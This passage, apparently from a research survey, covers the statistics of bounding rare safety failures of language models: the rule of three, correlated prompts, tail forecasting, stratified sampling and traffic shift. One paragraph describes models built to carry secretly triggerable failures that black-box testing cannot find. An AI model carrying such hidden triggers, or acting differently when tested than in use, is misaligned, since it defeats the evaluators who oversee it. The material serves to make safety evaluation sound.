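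## Can a small suite bound rare failures?

The experiments above measured errors in average scores. For severe failures, an evaluator often wants to show that they almost never happen, and the model typically has no failures on the suite. The usual standard error can't bound the failure rate in that case, because an estimated rate of zero gives an interval of zero width.

### A suite with no failures

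If the true failure rate over P is p, then n independent random prompts show no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all n prompts drawn independently from the deployment distribution, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 400 prompts the bound is 0.75%, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 400 less than one time in 20. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 6.1%. A single failure raises the exact bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.2%.

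Kaur used the same formula to calculate how many prompts an evaluator needs so that a model with a given failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The last column of the table shows these numbers, and the middle column shows the formula's results for a suite of 400 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance that 400 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
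|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 299,572 |

A suite of a few hundred prompts can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1%, but it is almost certain to miss failures that occur once in 10,000 prompts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 software engineering paper by Littlewood and Strigini to support the point that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes a very large number of tests.

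Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favors a failure rate of p/2 over a rate of p. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and p = 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. With p = 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. Showing that one model fails half as often as another is harder still. The evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

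Testing safeguards separately does not avoid the limit. Suppose a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and a filter misses it, and each passes all 400 of its tests. Multiplying the two 0.75% bounds, which gives about 0.006%, assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound that allows any dependence between them. Here it gives 3/800, or 0.37%, which is no better than the bound from 800 tests of the whole system.

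An evaluator who does see some failures may still worry about kinds that have not appeared yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper confidence bound on the total probability of unseen failure modes that holds no matter when the evaluator stops testing. Each of its simulated evaluations draws 3,000 sessions from a population of 4,961, which makes it several times larger than the suites considered here.

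### Related prompts count for less

The rule of three requires independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain families of similar ones. Suppose a suite has 40 templates with ten wordings of each, and the scores of two prompts from the same template have a correlation ρ of 0.1. The variance of the average score is then larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9,

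where m is the number of prompts per template. For estimating the mean, the 400 prompts are worth about 400/1.9 ≈ 211 independent ones.

Putting 211 into the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.4%. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance that a suite shows no failures. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same numbers, this model gives an upper bound of about 1.1%, compared with 0.75% for independent prompts.

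A clean suite gives no information about ρ, because all the scores are the same. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other models' results or assume a cautious value. Prompts drawn one at a time at random from a log do not have this problem, even if the log contains many near-duplicates, because each draw is independent.

Answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often users would receive a harmful answer.

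### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

All these bounds apply to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the error can be when the model fails in a region that makes up a share ε of the test distribution Q but a much larger share δ of P. The argument compares two models:

1. The models behave identically outside the region. Inside it, the unsafe model's failure rate is higher than the safe model's by h.
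2. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n test prompts falls in the region. The evaluator then has no way to tell which model produced the answers and has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The models' failure rates in deployment differ by δh. A single estimate cannot be close to both, so it is off by at least δh/2 for one of them.

Srivastava concludes that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

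(δh/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The three steps give twice this value, because Srivastava's proof is less direct and loses a factor of two. In the earlier example, a language makes up one in 10,000 test prompts and 90% of real requests. If the unsafe model always fails in that language and the safe one never does, the bound for 400 prompts is about 22 percentage points. The argument does not require the model to deceive anyone. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that developers tested mostly without snow but a customer drives in a snowy region.

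The bound is large only if δ is much larger than ε. If the evaluator samples from P, δ equals ε, and with 400 prompts the bound never exceeds 0.023 points. A region common enough to affect the overall failure rate would then probably appear in the suite. Random samples of real traffic therefore avoid the large error, but they still miss rare failures.

To include at least one prompt from the region with probability 1 − η, the evaluator needs about

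ln(1/η) / ε

random test prompts. For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05 this is 2,996, which is the rule of three solved for n.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case. Srivastava uses a random hash function to scatter failure regions over the input space, so every new prompt has the same probability ε of hitting one, whatever the evaluator has already seen. After n prompts, the chance of having found a failure is at most nε. Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain failures that someone with secret information can trigger at will, but that no evaluator with realistic computing power can find from inputs and outputs alone.

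These are results about the worst possible models. As Srivastava acknowledges, they don't imply that typical trained models contain such hidden regions.

### Why optimal design does not escape

Suppose an assistant fails on every question about drug doses but no others, and these questions make up 1% of requests and are all of medium length. If prompt length is the evaluator's only feature, the D-optimal suite for a straight line contains only the shortest and longest prompts, so it includes no dose questions, however large it is. The assistant passes every test, even though the largest prediction variance is as low as any design can make it. A random suite of 400 prompts has a 98% chance of including at least one dose question.

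The same problem affects any suite that a fixed rule chooses from the features. A model could pass all 400 prompts the rule picks and fail on the rest of the pool. Such a model exists for every random suite too, but it differs with each draw. If the failure region is fixed before the draw and has share p, a random suite of n prompts misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, whether or not the features reveal it. The 3/n bound depends on that random draw, so a k-center or D-optimal suite with no failures doesn't justify it.

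Optimal design does help if a feature identifies the region. Suppose questions about doses are one of 20 strata. A G-optimal design with equal noise gives each stratum 20 of the 400 prompts, while a simple random sample would contain about four questions about doses. If the assistant fails on all such questions, either suite will probably reveal it. If it fails on one in ten, a random draw of 20 questions has an 88% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 34% for a draw of four.

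### Assuming smoothness

If an evaluator assumes that similar prompts have similar failure rates, each clean result also limits the failure rate on nearby prompts. A failure region then cannot lie between the selected prompts if they are close enough together. The Lipschitz bound for k-center selection and the Gaussian process both make an assumption of this kind.

For harmful requests, the assumption can fail badly even when only the wording changes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used Grok-3 to rewrite each of 309 such requests in 25 ways, generally without changing the meaning. They estimated how often several small open models would give a harmful answer to each version. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording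 and 45% with the rewrite most likely to elicit one.

An embedding that captures meaning would place these two versions close together. If they were 0.1 apart, f would change by at least 4.5 per unit of distance, and the evaluator would need a covering radius of about 0.01 to keep the error from distance below five points. The example uses the worst of 25 rewrites, so most changes in wording have a smaller effect. f may also vary more smoothly across ordinary requests than across requests that a model has learned to refuse. But for rare safety failures, an evaluator should not assume that a clean result on one prompt extends to its paraphrases.

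### Oversampling suspected regions

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can sample more prompts there. If every failure lies in a region that makes up a share w of the deployment distribution P, and n random prompts from that region show no failures, the overall failure rate is at most about 3w/n. For w = 1% and n = 400, this bound is 0.0075%. Reaching the same bound by sampling from all of P would take 40,000 prompts with no failures. The bound is not valid if the model also fails outside the region.

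Splitting the suite between the region and the remaining traffic tests both. If 200 prompts from each part produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 1.5% in each. Failures inside the region then affect at most 0.015% of all requests, but the bound on the overall failure rate is close to 1.5%, twice that of a simple random sample of the same size.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies weighted sampling to mathematics problems that models almost always solve, and finds that it saves more samples when failures are more concentrated. With an evaluation size of one million, the estimated failure rates on one problem template were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some combinations of model and template showed no failures, but the upper limit on their failure rate was still 5.3 per million.

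Kaur makes a related case for expert red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make the model misbehave. If a red-teaming procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A benchmark that has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% needs about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. A whole red-teaming campaign counts as one attempt, even if the tester tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. These success rates are hypothetical, and an evaluator would have to measure them on models known to be safe or unsafe. A procedure that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence.

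### Extrapolating from the upper tail

A prompt that the model passes may still have a small failure probability, and a suite can contain many such prompts without showing any failures. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when the model gave its single most likely answer, but 74.0% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

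Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They call f(x) the elicitation probability of prompt x, and proceed as follows:

1. Measure f(x) for every prompt in the evaluation suite.
2. Convert each probability to the score ψ = −log(−log f(x)), which spreads out probabilities close to zero.
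3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to these logarithms.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N to forecast the highest f(x) among N deployment prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has an f(x) of at least 0.1%, and the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast for the highest failure probability among 100,000 prompts is then about 7.9%.

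Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model generated 100,000 prompts intended to obtain the answer. In most experiments, f(x) was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling answers. They compared the straight-line forecasts with a log-normal model, which treats all the scores in the suite as normally distributed. The table converts each method's average logarithmic error into a factor, so an error of 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

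| Forecast quantity | Evaluation prompts | Deployment prompts | Error, straight line | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest f(x) | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts with f(x) above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | Full set | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19 | 330 |

The straight line is clearly the better method, but a factor of 47 is still a large error. For the highest f(x), the average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 evaluation prompts to 22 with 1,000. Overall, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the average includes some very large misses. The straight line underestimated the highest f(x) 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

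The errors were much smaller in a more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key piece of the harmful information. Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and made forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest f(x) were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for using the highest value in the evaluation suite. The probabilities in this test were larger, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

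A small suite for this method still requires many runs. In the realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt, so a suite of 400 prompts would take 40,000 to 200,000 runs. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs by sampling from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, but the method needs access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

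### When the extrapolation fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two assumptions that the forecast needs. The logarithm of the share must keep falling in a straight line far beyond the highest score in the suite. The suite must also contain the kinds of prompts that produce the highest scores in deployment, which random selection from P does not ensure. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution and did not test what happens when that distribution changes.

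Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They defined failure as a reply that begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the method underestimated the highest failure probability for every model at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246.

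This test is harsher than a typical application, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest suite that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors come from each model's worst deployment size. But larger suites also had errors. For a similar score on Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the suite were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. Forecasts of reply length and the toxicity of text were also too high on average. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

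Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set, and predicted the risk from the worst unseen prompt well. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and rewrites of the same request could appear in both, so the test required little extrapolation.

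The most serious problem arises when the suite misses a rare kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 requests, a random suite of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none, while a million requests contain about 1,000. The fitted line then describes only the other kinds, whose scores may be unrelated to the missing kind's. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by common measures, including the Wasserstein distance, and still differ by any chosen amount at the one-in-N level if N is large enough. So a small measured distance between the test prompts and real traffic, of the kind Kaur calculated, would not be enough to justify the extrapolation.

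## How can the methods be combined in one suite?

A suite of 400 prompts can estimate both the overall failure rate and the failure rate on unusual requests, but it is too small to bound the rate of failures that occur once in 10,000 requests. Suppose the evaluator has a log of one million requests from last month and a rule that labels 90% ordinary and 10% unusual. The evaluator draws 250 ordinary and 150 unusual requests at random, runs the model once on each, and grades the answers.

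An unusual request is then 5.4 times as likely to enter the suite as an ordinary one. With failure rates of 1% and 20%, the suite contains about 2.5 ordinary and 30 unusual failures. The plain share of failures is 32.5/400 = 8.1%. Weighting each stratum by its share of the log gives the right answer:

0.9 × 2.5/250 + 0.1 × 30/150 = 2.9%.

The table compares this design with simple random sampling and Neyman allocation. The last column shows the results if the evaluator wrongly expected more failures among unusual requests, when both groups actually fail 1% of the time. Standard errors are in percentage points.

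| Ordinary and unusual prompts | Error, overall rate | Error, unusual requests | Error, overall rate, if both groups fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random, about 360 and 40 | 0.84 | 6.3 | 0.50 |
| Neyman, 276 and 124 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| Combined design, 250 and 150 | 0.65 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

The combined design estimates the overall rate almost as precisely as Neyman allocation does, and it halves the error for unusual requests compared with a simple random sample. If the evaluator guesses wrong about where failures occur, its error on the overall rate is 15% larger than a simple random sample's.

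*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) suggests grading at least 50 answers per stratum before using confidence intervals based on the normal distribution. Both strata meet that threshold, but 50 is too few when failures are rare. There is an 8% chance that none of the 250 ordinary prompts fails. In that case, the evaluator can use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 1.2% on their failure rate.

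### Spreading the draws within a stratum

The 150 unusual requests may by chance include too many long ones or too few in Spanish. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, review methods that make such samples less likely while keeping every prompt's selection probability known.

Balanced sampling makes each feature's weighted average in the suite match its average in the pool, exactly or nearly. Stratified sampling is a special case in which the features are stratum labels. For other features, the evaluator can use the cube method, which starts with the selection probabilities and changes them in random steps. Each step keeps the feature averages fixed and moves at least one probability to 0 or 1. Near the end, the averages may have to change slightly.

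Another option is the local pivotal method, which spreads the suite over feature space. Greene and Dasgupta (2026), in *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods*, describe it as follows:

1. Give every prompt its intended selection probability, here 150/100,000 = 0.0015 for each unusual request.
2. Pick an undecided prompt at random and find its nearest undecided neighbour. Call their probabilities a and b.
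3. If a + b is below 1, give one prompt the probability a + b and drop the other. Otherwise, select one prompt and give the other a + b − 1. Choose between the two at random, with chances that leave each prompt's expected probability unchanged.
4. Repeat until every prompt is either in or out.

Neighbouring prompts rarely enter the suite together, because selecting one makes the others less likely to be selected. An isolated prompt, such as a corrupted file, is no more likely to be selected than any other, whereas k-center selection tends to pick such prompts.

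Tillé and Wilhelm compared the methods by drawing 50 points from a 40 × 40 grid. They assigned every grid point to its nearest selected point and measured how unequal the groups were, with 0 meaning equal. The average inequality was 0.31 for simple random sampling, 0.21 for balancing on the two coordinates, 0.10 for 25 strata and 0.06 for the local pivotal method. A suite that matches the pool's averages can therefore still leave large gaps.

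Spreading the draws helps more when the features explain more of the variation in scores. Greene and Dasgupta simulated a population of 500 units in which two features explained nearly all the variation. With 50 units selected, the variance of the estimated mean was about a sixth of that from a simple random sample. Features of prompts usually explain much less of the variation. If they explain 10% of the variance in the scores, spreading the draws lowers the standard error for unusual requests from 3.3 to 3.1 points at best.

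The standard error also becomes harder to estimate. The usual formula requires the probability of selecting each pair of prompts together, which can be zero for close neighbours. Greene and Dasgupta tested several alternatives at four noise levels. Comparing each selected unit with its nearest selected neighbour overstated the variance by 15% to 36%. Their best method fits a Gaussian process to the scores, uses it to simulate the rest of the population, and redraws the sample many times. It overstated the variance by 1% to 8%, but they tested it on simulated continuous scores with two features, not on rare yes-or-no failures.

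A simpler choice is to use the formula for simple random sampling within each stratum. The resulting interval is about right on average when the features are uninformative, but too wide when they are informative. In the simulated population with the least noise, it is about 2.5 times as wide as necessary.

The rule of three still holds with the local pivotal method when all prompts in the stratum have equal selection probabilities. When two prompts compete, they are no more likely to both stay out of the suite than under independent draws. The chance of missing a failing region with share p of the stratum is therefore at most e^(−np), which is 5% when p is about 3/n.

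Drawing random suites until one looks balanced changes the prompts' selection probabilities in ways that are hard to calculate. Tillé and Wilhelm cite a finding that this method favours units near the centre of the feature space. BestRand, which keeps the best of 128 random suites, also leaves the selection probabilities unknown.

For a suite of 400 prompts, random sampling within strata is a sensible default. Spreading the prompts across the feature space is worth the extra work if the features have already predicted failures on held-out prompts.

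### Using a feature model without relying on it

The linear model and the Gaussian process can still improve the estimate after the evaluator has chosen the prompts at random. Model-assisted estimation applies the prediction-powered correction within strata, with the feature model g as the surrogate:

estimate = average of g over the pool + Σ Wₕ × (average of score − g in stratum h's sample).

In the earlier example, the failure rate is 0.1 + 0.8x² for prompt length x, and a straight line fitted only to the shortest and longest prompts predicts 90% everywhere. The true overall rate is 36.7%. In a separate random sample of 40 prompts, the average score is 53.3 points below the line's prediction, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 53.3 = 36.7%, with a standard error of 7.6 points. Using the right curve instead of the line would reduce the standard error to 6.6 points. The random sample therefore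 corrects the error from a bad model, while a good model reduces the number of prompts needed for the same precision.

The evaluator should not fit g to the same scores used to correct it. One solution is to split the suite into five parts and predict the scores in each part with a model fitted to the other four.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* tests the combination on two collections of student essays that people had already graded, using ChatGPT's scores as the predictions. The first task was to estimate a literacy programme's effect from 5,294 essays collected in an experiment, and the second was to estimate the mean score of 25,996 essays. The table shows the estimated variance with 30% of the essays graded, as a multiple of the variance with all of them graded.

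| Method | Literacy programme | Mean essay score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no predictions | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| Random sample with correction | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Proportional strata with correction | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Optimal strata with correction | 2.35 | 1.88 |

Adding proportional strata to the correction reduced the variance by 16% and 24%. It helped because ChatGPT's errors differed systematically between strata. In the larger collection, it overrated long essays with low predicted scores by 0.55 points on average, and short essays with high predicted scores by 3.38. Optimal allocation added little, even though it used the true error variances, which an evaluator would not know. The errors' standard deviations differed between strata by a factor of at most 1.6, compared with a factor of four for the failures in the running example. An evaluator with no reason to expect a difference as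 large as the one in the running example can use proportional allocation.

The table has no row for stratification without correction, so it does not show whether correction still helped after stratification. In the experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, correction added little after stratification, and curved corrections did no better than linear ones. Using too many strata can also increase the error. In one of their datasets, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 strata with two labels each, and using 20 strata gave a lower error.

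Merad and colleagues tested a way to correct a language-model judge that did not use strata based on scores. They used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations that experts had marked as safe or risky. The judge marked 65.5% of them as risky, 13 percentage points more than the experts did. Correcting the judge with 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, while intervals from the judge's verdicts alone contained it far less often. Dividing the conversations into five subject areas gave the largest gain.

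### Choosing the allocation in two stages

The 250–150 split relies on a guess about which requests fail more often. The evaluator could instead use part of the budget to find out. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when evaluating Chinese language models on 207,843 prompts. For each model, the system first runs 5% of the prompts in every stratum to estimate how much the scores vary. It then allocates the remaining runs by the Neyman formula with costs, and stops sampling a stratum when its confidence interval is narrow enough.

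Fang and colleagues report that the two-stage method reduced the cost of evaluating 304 models by 70%, from $69,000 to $20,700. They also ran 50 of the models on every prompt, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the two-stage ranking.

These savings do not apply to a suite of 400 prompts. The pilot alone takes about 10,400 prompts per model. If cost is proportional to the number of prompts, the whole procedure uses about 62,000, and a simple random sample of that size would estimate a model's average score with a standard error of at most 0.2 points. Fang and colleagues did not compare their method with simple random sampling. Their stopping rule uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that does not account for the variance of the scores. A stratum where the model always succeeds therefore needs as many prompts to reach a given confidence interval width as a stratum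 of the same size where the model fails half the time.

Pooling the pilot labels with later ones can also bias the estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested an unbiased alternative in which the pilot labels count only for their own prompts and the later labels represent the rest of the stratum. With proportional allocation, the alternative had about 19% higher mean squared error than averaging the same labels.

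They also tried averaging the pilot-based allocation with one based on the judge's scores. With all labels pooled, the averaged allocation beat the judge-based one for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on preference data. For the 19 systems, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For a few hundred prompts, an allocation fixed in advance is simpler and makes valid intervals easier to calculate.

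### When the traffic changes

The estimates so far describe last month's requests. Merad and colleagues say the assumption of a stable distribution is the one that fails most often in practice, typically because the evaluator collected the labels earlier than the data those labels are meant to correct.

Let Q be the distribution in the log and P the distribution today. Write r(x) = P(x)/Q(x) for how much more common an input has become, and μ for the mean of f under Q. This requires that every input possible today was also possible last month. Since r averages 1 over Q, r − 1 averages zero, so

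mean of f under P − μ = average over Q of (r(x) − 1)(f(x) − μ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (r(x) − 1)² over Q, so

change in the mean ≤ standard deviation of f × √χ².

Suppose the share of unusual requests rises from 10% to 25%, and the mix within each group stays the same. Then r is 2.5 for unusual requests and 0.83 for ordinary ones, which gives

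χ² = 0.1 × 1.5² + 0.9 × 0.167² = 0.25.

The mean can therefore move by at most half the standard deviation of f. For the assistant with the same 20% risk on every unusual request, that standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points, so the failure rate can rise from 2.9% to at most 5.75%. The actual new rate equals this limit, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%.

For the assistant that either always fails or never fails on a given request, the standard deviation is 16.8 points. With a divergence of 0.25, its failure rate could rise to about 11% if the failing requests became almost four times as common. A cautious evaluator who has one answer per prompt and knows only the size of the divergence has to allow for that rate. Starting from 4.2%, the upper end of the suite's interval, instead of 2.9% raises it to about 14%.

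If only the shares of the strata have changed, the evaluator can replace the old shares with the new ones and get 5.75% without grading anything. For a simple random sample, such reweighting reduces the effective sample size to

n_eff = (Σr)² / Σr² ≈ n / (1 + χ²) = 400 / 1.25 = 320.

This formula assumes that scores are equally noisy for all requests, but in the example the requests that gain weight are also the noisier ones. After reweighting, a simple random suite with 360 ordinary and 40 unusual prompts has a standard error of 1.6 points, about the same as 200 new random prompts would give. The suite of 250 and 150 has a standard error of 0.94 points, compared with 1.16 points for 400 new random prompts. Oversampling unusual requests therefore also keeps the estimate precise if those requests become more common.

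Evaluators can easily measure each stratum's share of new traffic, but the divergence calculated from these shares is only a lower limit, because requests may also have changed within a stratum. The bound is useless when the shift is large. For example, if a language grows from one in 10,000 requests to 90%, χ² is about 8,100, and reweighting 400 old prompts cannot make up for the missing data.

Regular checks on new traffic can detect such changes. But if each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of independent checks is 93%. Merad and colleagues provide a monitor that limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the evaluator checks, as long as the batches are large enough. It needs about 50 graded answers per batch. Because it averages over the whole history, it reacts slowly after a long stable period unless the evaluator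 restricts it to recent batches.

### Wording the coverage claim

Suppose the model fails three of the 250 ordinary prompts and 30 of the 150 unusual ones. The estimated overall failure rate, weighted by traffic share, is 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.1%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 1.7% to 4.5%, but it relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable with only three failures in a stratum. A safer method computes an exact 97.5% binomial interval for each stratum, then takes the traffic-weighted average of the lower limits and of the upper limits. This gives an overall interval of 1.5% to 6.3%. With at least 95% confidence, the intervals for both strata and the overall rate all contain their true values.

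A defensible claim based on this suite could read:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population and dates | One million text requests that users sent through the assistant's website from 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Features | One label per request, ordinary (90%) or unusual (10%), from a published rule that the evaluator applied to the whole log |
| Selection rule | 250 ordinary and 150 unusual requests, drawn at random within each group, with one answer per request |
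| Target | The average failure rate overall and in each group, not the failure rate on any single request |
| Estimates and joint 95% intervals | Overall 3.1% (1.5% to 6.3%), ordinary 1.2% (0.2% to 3.8%), unusual 20% (13% to 28%) |
| Assumptions | The grader recognises failures correctly, and the model behaves in the test as it does in use |
| Use after November | Valid only if the failure rate within each group stays the same; if unusual requests then rise to 25% of traffic, the overall estimate becomes 5.9% |
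| Inputs left out | Requests with uploaded files, traffic from other companies' programs, agent sessions, and users who opted out of data use |
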